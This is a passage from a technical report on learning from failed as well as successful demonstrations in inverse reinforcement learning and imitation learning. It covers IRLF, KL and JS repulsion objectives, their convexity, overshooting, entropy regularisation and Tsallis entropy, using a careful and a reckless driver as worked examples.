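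where $\theta$ is a set of weights that the optimiser chooses along with the policy. (Their paper writes $\lambda$ for $1/\alpha$.) For a given gap the best weights are $\theta=\alpha z$, and substituting them turns the last two terms into $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|z\|^2$. This simplification, derived here, shows that IRLF rewards the squared distance between the learner's features and those of the failures.

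Each round of training has four steps:

1. Find the best policy, with an entropy bonus, for the reward $\sum_k (w^G_k+w^B_k)\,\phi_k(s,a)$, where $\phi_k$ is the $k$-th feature.
2. Compute that policy's feature counts, once from the starting states of the good demonstrations and once from those of the failures.
3. Adjust $w^G$ by a small step that brings the learner's counts closer to $\mu_G$.
4. Set $w^B=\alpha z$.

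When successes and failures agree on a feature, its gap soon becomes small, so the failures have little effect on it. This matters because a failed attempt may be wrong in only one respect. If the reckless driver keeps to the lane as well as the careful one, a learner that matches the careful driver's lane-keeping makes that part of $z$ nearly zero.

However, the repulsion can push the learner away from the failures even when this takes it further from the successes. Suppose good parking attempts end 20 cm from the kerb, failed ones end 40 cm from it, and the learner currently stops at 60 cm. The gap between the learner and the failures is +20, so $w^B$ rewards stopping even further out, and only $w^G$ brings the car back. The two sets of weights can also make training oscillate, because $w^G$ moves in small steps while $w^B$ jumps to its new value. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start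 with $\alpha$ close to zero and raise it by a constant factor each round up to a maximum. Osa and colleagues' survey describes this as first finding good weights for the successes and then turning to the failures.

### What the failures added in the experiments

In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a target while an obstacle moved around. Shiarlis and colleagues generated the successful demonstrations from one reward function and the failed ones from another, then scored each learner on both. A good learner scores high on the first and low on the second. They compared IRLF with the same method trained only on successes, over 20 runs of 60 rounds.

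| Scenario | Successes show | Failures show | Effect of adding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Running into the obstacle | Higher good score, similar bad score |
| Overlapping | Reaching the target, avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the target, running into the obstacle | Higher good score, but the bad score stays up because both rewards favour the target |
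| Complementary | Reaching the target only | Running into the obstacle only | Higher good score, lower bad score |

The complementary case is the clearest argument for negative demonstrations, because its successful demonstrations contain no information about the obstacle. Even in the contrasting case, the reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, while IRLF's was low there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) cites IRLF as evidence that failures make reward learning less ambiguous, because they rule out some of the rewards that explain the good behaviour equally well.

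IRLF also did better on a 512-state manufacturing problem. For a third test, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 trajectories of an expert steering a telepresence robot politely around a person. In a simulator, they collected 59 failures by driving into, following or crowding people. IRLF again scored higher on the good reward, and the gradual schedule removed the oscillation. But the two "true" rewards in this test came from running inverse reinforcement learning on the two datasets, so the test measured how well IRLF recovered another algorithm's reward. The researchers did not try the result on the robot. All the methods also had similar scores on the bad reward, so imitating the expert was apparently enough to avoid the rude behaviour.

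The objective gives another reason for caution (derived here). If successes and failures begin in the same states and use the same features, the learner's two sets of counts are identical, and the matching condition fixes both at $\mu_G$. The failure term is then the constant $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\mu_G-\mu_B\|^2$, so the failures cannot change which policy is best, only how training reaches it. Shiarlis and colleagues seem to have used one set of starting states for both kinds of demonstration in most of the simulated comparisons, so part of the measured advantage may be faster training. One further experiment used different starting states for the two kinds, with up to 2,000 for the successes and 5 for the failures. IRLF still came closer to the expert, though again after only 60 rounds.

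### From linear features to learned ones

IRLF needs labelled successes and failures, a list of features whose weighted sum gives the reward, and a model of the environment for replanning in every round. Later work relaxed the feature requirement in particular. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) took the features from the second-to-last layer of a neural network and used the learner's own failed attempts as the negative data. The system learned grid navigation and a parking task with about 5,000 states from fewer demonstrations than standard maximum entropy learning needed. However, it also asked a person for help at chosen subgoals, and the failure term was never removed on its own for comparison, so it is unknown how much the failures contributed.

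In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and Zhang moved to continuous control and used failed grasps to constrain which rewards are plausible. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) replaced the feature list with a discriminator trained to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from past failures.

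If there is one indicator feature for each state-action pair, the feature counts equal the occupancy measure up to the factor $1-\gamma$. IRLF would then have to match $\rho_G$ exactly, so it could not move away from $\rho_B$. With the subtracted objective, the learner can match the good demonstrator less closely in order to move further from the bad one.

### How far the learner overshoots

Hoang and colleagues use the KL divergence for both terms:

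$$f(\rho)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_G)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_B).$$

Subtracting the second divergence is new. Earlier offline methods had a similar two-term objective but added this divergence. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DemoDICE, whose second term keeps the learner close to a larger set of imperfect recordings.

Writing out the logarithms and collecting terms gives

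$$f(\rho)=(1-\alpha)\sum_x\rho(x)\log\rho(x)-\sum_x\rho(x)\big[\log\rho_G(x)-\alpha\log\rho_B(x)\big],$$

where $x$ stands for a state-action pair. The first sum is the negative of the entropy of $\rho$, so minimising $f$ spreads the learner over many pairs with a strength of $1-\alpha$. The second sum is an ordinary expected reward, with $\log\rho_G-\alpha\log\rho_B$ as the reward for each pair. Raising $\alpha$ therefore does two things: it penalises the bad demonstrator's habits more, and it weakens the force that keeps the learner's behaviour varied.

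The minimiser has a simple form if we ignore the environment's dynamics and let the learner choose any distribution over pairs. For $\alpha<1$, setting the derivative for each pair equal to a constant, so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$(1-\alpha)\log\rho(x)=\log\rho_G(x)-\alpha\log\rho_B(x)+\text{constant},$$

and so (derived here)

$$\rho(x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\rho_G(x)}{\rho_B(x)^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}=\ \rho_G(x)\left(\frac{\rho_G(x)}{\rho_B(x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

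In the right-hand form, the learner starts from the good demonstrator's distribution and multiplies each pair's weight by the ratio of its weight under the good demonstrator to its weight under the bad one, raised to a power. That power is 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 9 at $\alpha=0.9$, and it goes to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Suppose there are three state-action pairs, which are braking early for a light, changing lanes, and closing up on the car in front. The careful driver's occupancy is $\rho_G=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and the reckless driver's is $\rho_B=(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)$, so the ratios $\rho_G/\rho_B$ are 6, 1 and 1/6. At $\alpha=0.5$ the unnormalised values are $0.6\times6=3.6$, $0.3$ and $0.1/6\approx0.017$. Dividing by their sum, 3.917, gives about (0.92, 0.08, 0.004).

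| $\alpha$ | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up | KL from good | KL from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.27 | 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.50 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.00000005 | almost 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

At every positive $\alpha$, the learner overshoots the careful driver (the good demonstrator) by braking early more often. The trade-off gets much worse as $\alpha$ increases. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the learner 0.15 farther from the reckless driver and only 0.01 farther from the careful one, but raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the learner 0.21 farther from the careful driver.

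The lane-change column is more worrying. Both drivers change lanes equally often, so the data give no evidence that changing lanes is bad. The learner still almost stops doing it, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and early braking takes the share that lane changes had.

Overshooting is an improvement if the careful driver is imperfect. If braking early is worth 1, changing lanes 0 and closing up −1, the careful driver averages 0.5 and the learner at $\alpha=0.5$ averages 0.91. But if the car has to change lanes to reach its exit, the same learner may miss it. And if the good demonstrator is already optimal and the recordings are unlimited, the learner does best with $\alpha=0$, because that setting reproduces $\rho_G$ exactly. A negative term can therefore help only if the good demonstrator is flawed or recordings are limited. Chirra and colleagues point out that in practice a learner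 has a finite set of demonstrations and never the true occupancy measure.

The value of $f$ at its minimum shows which pairs dominate. It equals $-\alpha$ times the Rényi divergence of order $1/(1-\alpha)$ from $\rho_G$ to $\rho_B$ (derived here). *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) defines this family as

$$D_\beta(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\beta-1}\log\sum_x P(x)^\beta\, Q(x)^{1-\beta}.$$

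As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the order $\beta$ goes to infinity, and the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $\rho_G/\rho_B$, which is $\log 6$ in the example. The outcome then depends on one pair, and with real recordings that pair's ratio is often the least reliable, because the pair tends to appear only once or twice in the bad demonstrator's data.

### What the environment prevents

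A learner's occupancy measure must satisfy the Bellman flow equations, so not every distribution is achievable. For the two motorway drivers' state distributions, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the formula gives about (0.985, 0.015) at $\alpha=0.5$. No policy can achieve this, because even a driver who always eases off is far from the car in front for only 0.8 of the drive. The objective keeps improving up to that limit, so the best available policy is the careful driver's.

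The learner thus has little room to overshoot if the good demonstrator is already as far from the bad one as the environment allows. Most tasks leave plenty of room. In a driving task, for example, the car can go slower than any careful driver would, or park.

### Why $\alpha=1$ is the boundary

Minimising $f$ is much easier if $f$ is convex, because every local minimum is then a global one. Convexity also lets us swap the maximum and minimum, as in the derivation of GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning. However, $f$ is not obviously convex. Each KL divergence is convex, a standard result stated in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), but subtracting a convex function usually destroys convexity.

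Hoang and colleagues prove that $f$ is nevertheless convex in the occupancy measure whenever $\alpha\le1$. The rearranged formula above contains the whole argument:

1. The function $\rho\log\rho$ has second derivative $1/\rho$, which is positive, so it is convex.
2. Its coefficient in $f$ is $1-\alpha$, which is not negative when $\alpha\le1$.
3. Everything else in $f$ is linear in $\rho$, and adding a linear function doesn't affect convexity.

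(The printed proof omits the logarithms on $\rho_G$ and $\rho_B$ in the linear term, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) The Bellman flow equations are also linear, so the whole problem is convex over occupancy measures, though generally not over policies. Hoang and colleagues use this result to derive ContraDICE, an algorithm that learns from recorded data.

The proof relies on a special property of KL, which is that the curvature of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_B)$ is $1/\rho$ for any demonstrator. The two terms therefore have the same curvature, and subtracting $\alpha$ times one cancels a fraction $\alpha$ of the other's curvature.

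At $\alpha=1$ the nonlinear terms cancel and only the linear part remains. The learner then maximises the expected value of $\log(\rho_G/\rho_B)$, which Hoang and colleagues identify as ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. In the three-pair example the rewards are 1.79, 0 and −1.79, and the best choice is to brake early every time. With dynamics, this is the standard linear programme that Kim and colleagues set out, which maximises a reward over the set of valid occupancy measures. In a finite problem that set has flat sides and corners, so a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The learner therefore no longer tries to match the good demonstrator's mixture of behaviours.

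Above $\alpha=1$ the coefficient $1-\alpha$ is negative and $f$ is concave, so its minima lie at the corners. Without dynamics, every corner is a local minimum (derived here), because the slope of $(1-\alpha)\rho\log\rho$ is infinitely steep upwards at $\rho=0$. For example, at $\alpha=2$, $f$ is 1.28 for a learner that always closes up on the car in front, as the reckless driver most often does, and −4.09 for one that always brakes early. But $f$ rises if the first learner moves less than about 1.3% of its time to early braking, so an optimiser that takes small steps can stay stuck on the behaviour it was supposed to avoid. Hoang and colleagues limit their method to $\alpha\le1$ and list larger values as an open problem.

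### Pairs the bad demonstrator never visited

Although $f$ is convex, it can still fall to minus infinity. Suppose the reckless driver never brakes early, so that $\rho_B=(0,\,0.3,\,0.7)$. Then any learner that brakes early has an infinite KL divergence from $\rho_B$, whether it does so 1% or 60% of the time. The objective is minus infinity in both cases, so it can't be used to rank them. The minus sign turns KL's unlimited penalty for doing things a demonstrator never does into an unlimited reward for doing anything the bad demonstrator happened not to do.

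If neither demonstrator visits the pair, as is usual in a large environment, both divergences are infinite and their difference is undefined. A learned discriminator gives finite estimates instead, but it makes them in regions where it has no data.

Reversing the order inside the divergences makes matters worse. The objective $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_G\,\|\,\rho)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_B\,\|\,\rho)$ equals a constant minus

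$$\sum_x\big[\rho_G(x)-\alpha\rho_B(x)\big]\log\rho(x).$$

Minimising it raises the log-probability of the good data and lowers that of the bad data, which is probably the first thing a programmer would try. Wherever $\alpha\rho_B$ exceeds $\rho_G$, the objective falls without limit as $\rho$ goes to zero. In the original three-pair example this happens at any $\alpha$ above 1/6. Below that value the minimiser is $(\rho_G-\alpha\rho_B)/(1-\alpha)$, which at $\alpha=0.1$ gives (0.66, 0.30, 0.04) and leaves the harmless lane changes alone. The reversed order thus behaves better than the usual one at very small weights and fails completely at moderate ones. (Both results are derived here and ignore the dynamics.)

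### The guarantee fails for GAIL's divergence

With GAIL's divergence, the objective becomes $\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_G)-\alpha\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_B)$. Hoang and colleagues warn that their convexity result does not extend to other divergences in the same family, and that convexity can fail on state-action pairs the good demonstrator never visits. A calculation done for this report shows that, with JS, convexity fails at every positive $\alpha$.

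Let $p$ be the learner's occupancy of one pair and $q$ a demonstrator's. That pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\Big[p\log\frac{2p}{p+q}+q\log\frac{2q}{p+q}\Big]$$

to the JS divergence. The first derivative with respect to $p$ is $\tfrac12\log\frac{2p}{p+q}$, and the second is

$$\frac{q}{2p(p+q)}.$$

This curvature depends on $q$, unlike that of KL. Where only the bad demonstrator goes, $q=0$, so the attraction term has no curvature. The repulsion term contributes $-\alpha\rho_B/\big(2p(p+\rho_B)\big)$, which is negative for any $\alpha>0$.

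Occupancies must sum to 1, so one pair's occupancy can't change alone, and a complete proof has to move occupancy between two such pairs. Suppose the reckless driver spends 0.4 of the time tailgating and 0.4 running red lights, the careful driver does neither, and the learner spends 0.2 on the two together. If the learner splits this evenly, the two pairs contribute 0.096 to its JS divergence from the reckless driver. If it puts all 0.2 on either one, they contribute 0.156. The attraction term is the same in all three cases, and the objective subtracts the divergence from the reckless driver, so the objective is higher at the even split than at either extreme. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so the objective isn't convex.

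In the example, the learner also has an odd incentive to concentrate its remaining bad behaviour on one habit, because that makes its behaviour less like the reckless driver's mixture of habits. Training may settle on either habit, depending on where it starts.

### Limited and unlimited repulsion

Because the JS divergence never exceeds $\log2$, repulsion can lower the objective by at most $0.69\,\alpha$, and no single unusual pair can make the objective infinite. The learner also overshoots less. In the three-pair example, a numerical minimisation done here, again without dynamics, gives about (0.82, 0.18, 0.007) at $\alpha=0.5$, compared with (0.92, 0.08, 0.004) for KL. At $\alpha=0.9$ early braking makes up 99.4% of behaviour with JS, so bounding the divergence delays this concentration but doesn't prevent it.

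If the two demonstrators share no state-action pair, the JS version doesn't overshoot. At $\rho_\pi=\rho_G$ the first divergence is at its minimum, 0, and the second is at its maximum, $\log2$, so copying the good demonstrator is optimal for every $\alpha$. The two motorway drivers are an example if we count actions as well as states. The negative demonstrations then leave the best policy unchanged and can only affect how training reaches it.

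The limit also means that the negative term has no gradient once the learner shares no state-action pair with the bad demonstrator. The JS divergence is then exactly $\log2$, however different their behaviour is. A car that follows half a metre further back than the reckless driver gets the same credit as one that leaves a safe gap. The gradient can also vanish from the first update if the discriminator memorises a handful of bad recordings. The learner then appears to have moved away from the bad demonstrator, although the negative term has no influence on training. KL would still have a gradient whenever the two distributions overlap even slightly, but its repulsion is unlimited.

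*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by not subtracting anything. It uses one demonstrator who is safe but possibly slow and another who performs well but may break safety rules. The learner minimises its KL divergence from the second demonstrator while staying within the state-action pairs that the first visits. If the safe driver in the three-pair example never closed up on the car in front, the rule would remove that pair from the reckless driver's (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and rescale the other two to give (0.25, 0.75, 0). The rule limits which pairs the learner may visit but not how often, so the learner doesn't have to copy the safe driver's slowness. It also doesn't reward the learner for moving ever further from a demonstrator.

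Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that exactly satisfies the rule avoids unsafe regions with high probability. The method also assumes that some policy can stay within the behaviour that both demonstrators show, because without overlap every permitted policy is infinitely far from the second demonstrator. It treats the reckless driver as worth copying wherever the safe driver has been. This is suitable if the reckless driver is fast and careless, but not if that driver's aims are wrong.

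## Entropy regularisation and collapse

With the repulsion weight $\alpha$ at 0.9, the learner in the three-pair example brakes early almost all the time and gives up lane changes, although the data contain no evidence against them. Its policy has collapsed onto one action. Training can also collapse when the learning signal fails and the policy stops improving. The usual protection is the entropy bonus already in GAIL's objective, $-\lambda H(\pi)$, which favours random action choices. A negative term makes this bonus more important, but the bonus applies only to the choice of actions, so the learner can still collapse onto a few states.

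### What the bonus does in GAIL

The entropy bonus adds $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ to the reward for each action. With $\lambda=1$, it adds 4.6 for an action that the policy chooses 1% of the time and 0.69 for one that it chooses half the time.

This extra reward keeps the learner exploring. A motorway learner that almost always accelerates may finish a whole batch of drives without easing off, so the discriminator has no examples of easing off to reward. The extra reward makes the learner more likely to ease off even without a reward from the discriminator.

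The bonus also makes the optimal policy unique. Ho and Ermon proved that causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so subtracting it from a convex objective leaves only one minimum. This uniqueness matters most for methods that match only feature counts. GAIL has a unique optimum even without the bonus, provided the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, because the JS divergence is zero only when the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures are equal.

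Entropy regularisation stops the learner from copying the demonstrator exactly. Suppose the careful driver's occupancy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for braking early, changing lanes and closing up on the car in front. A learner that minimises its KL divergence from this driver, with entropy weight $\lambda=0.5$ and no bad demonstrator, ends at about (0.52, 0.33, 0.16). Its occupancy for closing up therefore rises from the driver's 0.1 to about 0.16.

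GAIL's original experiments say little about whether this cost is worth paying, because Ho and Ermon used the bonus only on Reacher, the arm-reaching task. Their appendix gives these average scores, where the expert scores −4.1:

| Demonstrations | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −67.2 | −32.4 | −46.7 | −11.0 |
| 11 | −6.1 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −6.2 |
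| 18 | −8.3 | −5.7 | −5.0 | −4.8 |

The gain from $\lambda=0.001$ with four demonstrations was statistically significant, but the bonus made things slightly worse with 11.

The large comparison by Orsini and colleagues also suggests that ordinary imitation doesn't need entropy regularisation. They varied the entropy settings of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and did not single out either setting as important. SAC, which keeps the policy's entropy above a set minimum, performed about as well overall as two algorithms that train deterministic policies. However, none of these experiments included a bad demonstrator.

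### How repulsion uses up the spreading force

The KL objective includes the entropy of the occupancy measure, which spreads out the learner's behaviour. This entropy term has a coefficient of 1 in ordinary imitation and $1-\alpha$ with repulsion, so at $\alpha=0.9$ it has a tenth of its ordinary weight.

In a problem with one state, the entropy of the occupancy measure and the causal entropy are the same thing. Adding $-\lambda H$ raises the strength to $1-\alpha+\lambda$, and the minimiser becomes (derived here)

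$$\rho(x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\rho_G(x)}{\rho_B(x)^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha+\lambda}}.$$

The table gives the result for the three-pair example, with the reckless driver at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and $\alpha=0.9$.

| $\lambda$ | Exponent | Brake early | Change lanes | Close up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | almost 1 | 0.00000005 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
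| 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

An entropy weight of 0.1 hardly helps, while 0.5 brings lane changes back to 6% of behaviour. Setting $\lambda=\alpha$ fully restores ordinary imitation's pressure towards varied behaviour. At $\lambda=2$ the learner tailgates more often than the careful driver does, so too much entropy brings back the behaviour the negative term was meant to remove.

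The bonus also extends the range of safe repulsion weights. In the one-state problem, the objective stays convex up to $\alpha=1+\lambda$. At $\alpha=1$, where the learner would otherwise choose a single action, $\lambda=0.5$ gives action probabilities of about (0.97, 0.03, 0.0008).

Without an entropy bonus, the JS version of the objective isn't convex at any positive $\alpha$, but a large enough bonus makes it convex. The repulsion term contributes a negative curvature of at most $\alpha/(2\rho)$ on each pair and the entropy bonus contributes $+\lambda/\rho$, so the objective is convex whenever $\lambda\ge\alpha/2$ (derived here). For example, at $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the learner that spends 0.2 of its time on the reckless driver's two bad habits no longer has an incentive to specialise in one. The habits contribute −0.327 to the objective if the learner splits that time evenly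 and −0.317 if it concentrates on one.

### Varied actions, few states

With more than one state, the entropy of the occupancy measure has two parts:

$$-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\rho(s,a)\;=\;H_S(\pi)+H(\pi).$$

The state entropy $H_S$ measures how evenly the learner divides its time among states, and the causal entropy $H$ measures how random its actions are once it is there. Substituting this into the KL objective with an entropy bonus gives

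$$-(1-\alpha)\,H_S(\pi)\;-\;(1-\alpha+\lambda)\,H(\pi)\;+\;\text{expected costs}.$$

Repulsion weakens both parts, and $\lambda$ restores only the second.

Suppose a car starts each drive at a junction, takes either the ring road or the road through town, and stays on it. On either road it picks a lane at random at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the junction accounts for 1% of the occupancy and the chosen road for 99%. Using both roads equally instead of only one raises the sum of state and causal entropy by 0.69, but only 0.007 of this is causal entropy, because the car chooses its road only once per drive. Its random lane choices keep the causal entropy high whichever road it takes.

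Now suppose the careful driver uses the two roads equally and the reckless driver takes the ring road 40% of the time. At $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0$, the learner takes the ring road on 97.5% of its drives. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowers this only to 97.0%, whereas the same weight on the entropy of the whole occupancy measure would lower it to 65% (derived here). Action entropy can therefore look healthy in a training log even when the learner has almost stopped using one of the roads.

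### Rewarding visits to many states

A bonus for the whole occupancy measure is harder to compute, because the learner can sample from $\rho_\pi$ but has no formula for it. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal et al., 2020) gets around this with Neural Density Imitation, which uses the same rearrangement of the KL divergence. First, a neural network estimates $\log\rho_G$ from the demonstrations. Then reinforcement learning uses that estimate as a fixed reward and adds a bonus for occupancy entropy. The method doesn't train a discriminator alongside the policy, so it avoids the alternating updates that make GAIL unstable.

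For the bonus, the researchers proved a lower bound on occupancy entropy that holds under an assumption about the environment. The bound adds the policy's causal entropy to the mutual information between consecutive states, which measures how much knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next one. Mutual information is high where the policy is still predictable. Together, the two terms lead the learner to states where it acts predictably and then make it act more randomly there. Kim, Jindal and colleagues use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate how this differs from rewarding only random actions. A player must make a long series of deliberate moves to reach new levels, so a learner rewarded only for random actions would rarely leave the first.

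They varied the weight of the mutual-information term on simulated robots, with one demonstration each, but did not run that game. The table shows scores and, in brackets, the distance between the learner's action choices and the expert's. A random policy has a distance of 1.

| Weight | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5697 (0.32) | 4158 (0.51) | 5752 (0.41) |
| 0.005 | 4511 (0.17) | 4293 (0.32) | 5305 (0.12) |
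| 0.1 | 103 (1.41) | −1021 (2.41) | 142 (0.89) |
| Expert | 4142 | 4362 | 5417 |

At the smallest weight, which leaves almost only action entropy, the simulated cheetah ran faster than its expert but imitated it less closely. The researchers explain that the learner concentrated on the expert's most typical behaviour. This helps if that behaviour is also the best, but does harm if a rarer one is needed, such as changing lanes for an exit. At the largest weight, the entropy bonus outweighed the imitation reward, and the learner failed on all three tasks.

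The same procedure could also use data from a bad demonstrator, with the reward $\log\rho_G-\alpha\log\rho_B$. The designer could then give the occupancy bonus any weight, not just the $1-\alpha$ that repulsion leaves. This extension is a suggestion made here, and it would depend heavily on the density estimates. When the researchers used a different kind of density model on Ant, it assigned high density to behaviour the expert had not shown. The learner settled into that behaviour and scored 555, compared with 4293 for the better model. Estimating the bad demonstrator's density as well would add more errors. That estimate would be least reliable where the bad demonstrator has no data, which is also where $-\alpha\log\rho_B$ is largest.

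### Random behaviour is easy to spot

There is also evidence against a strong entropy bonus early in training. Kobayashi, Horii and colleagues (2019) point out in *Situated GAIL* that a discriminator easily distinguishes a very random policy from an expert's. The discriminator can then become too accurate before the policy has learned anything, which collapses the learning signal.

Their method learns several tasks at once, using a discriminator of the kind introduced by AIRL. That discriminator's formula includes the policy's own action probabilities, so an entropy bonus with $\lambda=1$ appears in the policy's objective automatically. Kobayashi and colleagues added a correction that lets them choose the weight. (Their $\beta$ is $1-\lambda$.)

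They tested four settings in an 11 by 11 grid world with two goals, giving the learner five demonstrations of each.

| $\lambda$ during training | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | Fast learning, lower final performance |
| 0.4 throughout | Slower learning, better final performance |
| Rising from 0.1 to 0.4 | Fast learning and high final performance |
| Rising from 0.1 to 1 | Fast at first, then performance fell |

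They attribute the late fall in the last setting to a policy that had become nearly uniform. In an earlier comparison with 30 demonstrations of each goal, $\lambda=0.1$ and the uncorrected $\lambda=1$ reached similar final performance, but $\lambda=0.1$ got there much sooner. The lower final performance at $\lambda=0.1$ may therefore come from having few demonstrations, which leaves the learner more to discover by itself.

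This seems to contradict the motorway example, in which random actions helped a learner that had nothing in common with its demonstrator. The difference probably lies in the number of possible actions. A random motorway driver eases off half the time, so its behaviour overlaps with the careful driver's. The simulated humanoid has 17 action dimensions, and a random action would take 131,072 tries on average just to match the right signs in all of them. The discriminator could label nearly everything such a policy did as the learner's.

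Another remedy is to weaken the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues tried an entropy bonus on the discriminator's output, which pulls that output towards one half. This bonus is separate from the policy's entropy, and it worked well only with a very low discriminator learning rate.

A rising $\lambda$ would suit a learner with a bad demonstrator, since inverse reinforcement learning from failure already raises $\alpha$ gradually. Raising both at the same rate would keep $1-\alpha+\lambda$ constant. The *Situated GAIL* experiments had no negative demonstrations, so they don't show whether raising both works.

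### Ruling out actions completely

Regularising with ordinary entropy keeps the probability of every action above zero. The slope of $-p\log p$ becomes infinitely steep as $p$ approaches zero, so giving an action a tiny probability always adds more entropy bonus than it loses in expected reward. A learner that is supposed to stop running red lights therefore keeps some probability of running them.

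Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replace causal entropy with

$$W(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[1-\pi(a|s)\big].$$

This Tsallis entropy is also strictly concave in the occupancy measure, but its slope at zero is finite. In each state the best policy is $\pi(a|s)=\max(q(s,a)/\lambda-\tau,\,0)$, where $q$ is the long-run value of the action and the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Any action with $q(s,a)/\lambda \le \tau$ has zero probability.

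In the three-pair example at $\alpha=1$, the rewards are 1.79, 0 and −1.79. Tsallis entropy with $\lambda=2$ gives the pairs probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Ordinary entropy with $\lambda=0.6$ produces almost the same mixture of braking and lane changes, but it gives closing up a probability of 0.0024, or about 15 occurrences in the 6,000 state-action pairs of a ten-minute drive.

The threshold can also remove harmless actions. Lane changes disappear completely when $\lambda$ is below 1.79, and closing up returns when $\lambda$ is above 5.4 (derived here), so Tsallis entropy suits avoidance only with a well-chosen weight. Like ordinary causal entropy, it measures the randomness of actions, so it would not stop the learner at the junction from abandoning one of its roads.

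For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues use a policy that mixes several Gaussians, each centred on a different action. The Tsallis entropy of this mixture has an exact formula and is higher when the centres are far apart. In one test, agents trained on 300 demonstrations had to reach any of four attracting points while avoiding four repelling ones. The mixture-based and multi-behaviour methods all achieved similar average returns, but only the Tsallis version learned to reach all four goals. Versions of GAIL with the same number of components lost some of them. Average return did not reveal this collapse because an agent that reliably reaches one goal scores as well as an agent that reaches all four.

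The method also outperformed the alternatives on three of four simulated robot tasks and tied on the fourth. On Reacher, it did best with every number of demonstrations tested. The researchers ran each setting three times and searched for the best number of mixture components. The repelling points were part of the environment's reward, and every demonstration came from a policy that avoided them, so the experiments tested whether the method preserves good behaviour, not whether it moves away from bad data.

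### Staying close to a reference policy

An entropy bonus pulls the learner towards uniformly random behaviour, because $-H(\pi)$ is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from a uniform policy. A designer who already has a reasonable policy can pull the learner towards that policy instead. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) found that using such a reference policy makes it possible to learn from negative examples alone.

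Their objective for rejected actions is to maximise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi(a|s)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\kappa$ is the weight they call $\beta$. The first part lowers the probability of rejected actions, and the second preserves what the reference does. They derived this from the fact that an action's chance of success is one minus its chance of failure. The target policy is the reference with its failures removed.

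A small calculation shows why the second part is essential (derived here). Let the policy keep one adjustable score per action, and let $r(a)$ be the share of rejected samples that are action $a$. Each gradient step changes the score in proportion to

$$\kappa\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-r(a)-(\kappa-1)\,\pi(a).$$

When $\kappa$ is above 1, the last term lowers the score of any action that has become too common. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the term changes sign and raises the scores of common actions, which become more common until the policy collapses. The quantity $\kappa-1$ thus plays the same role as $1-\alpha$ in the KL objective.

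Suppose the reference policy brakes early, changes lanes and closes up with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and every rejected sample is a case of closing up. At $\kappa=10/3$ the learned policy settles at (0.57, 0.43, 0). It no longer closes up, and the ratio of braking to lane changes is still 4 to 3. Subtracting KL divergences, by contrast, nearly eliminated lane changes. At $\kappa=5$ the policy stays too close to the reference and still closes up one time in eight. At $\kappa=1$ it always brakes.

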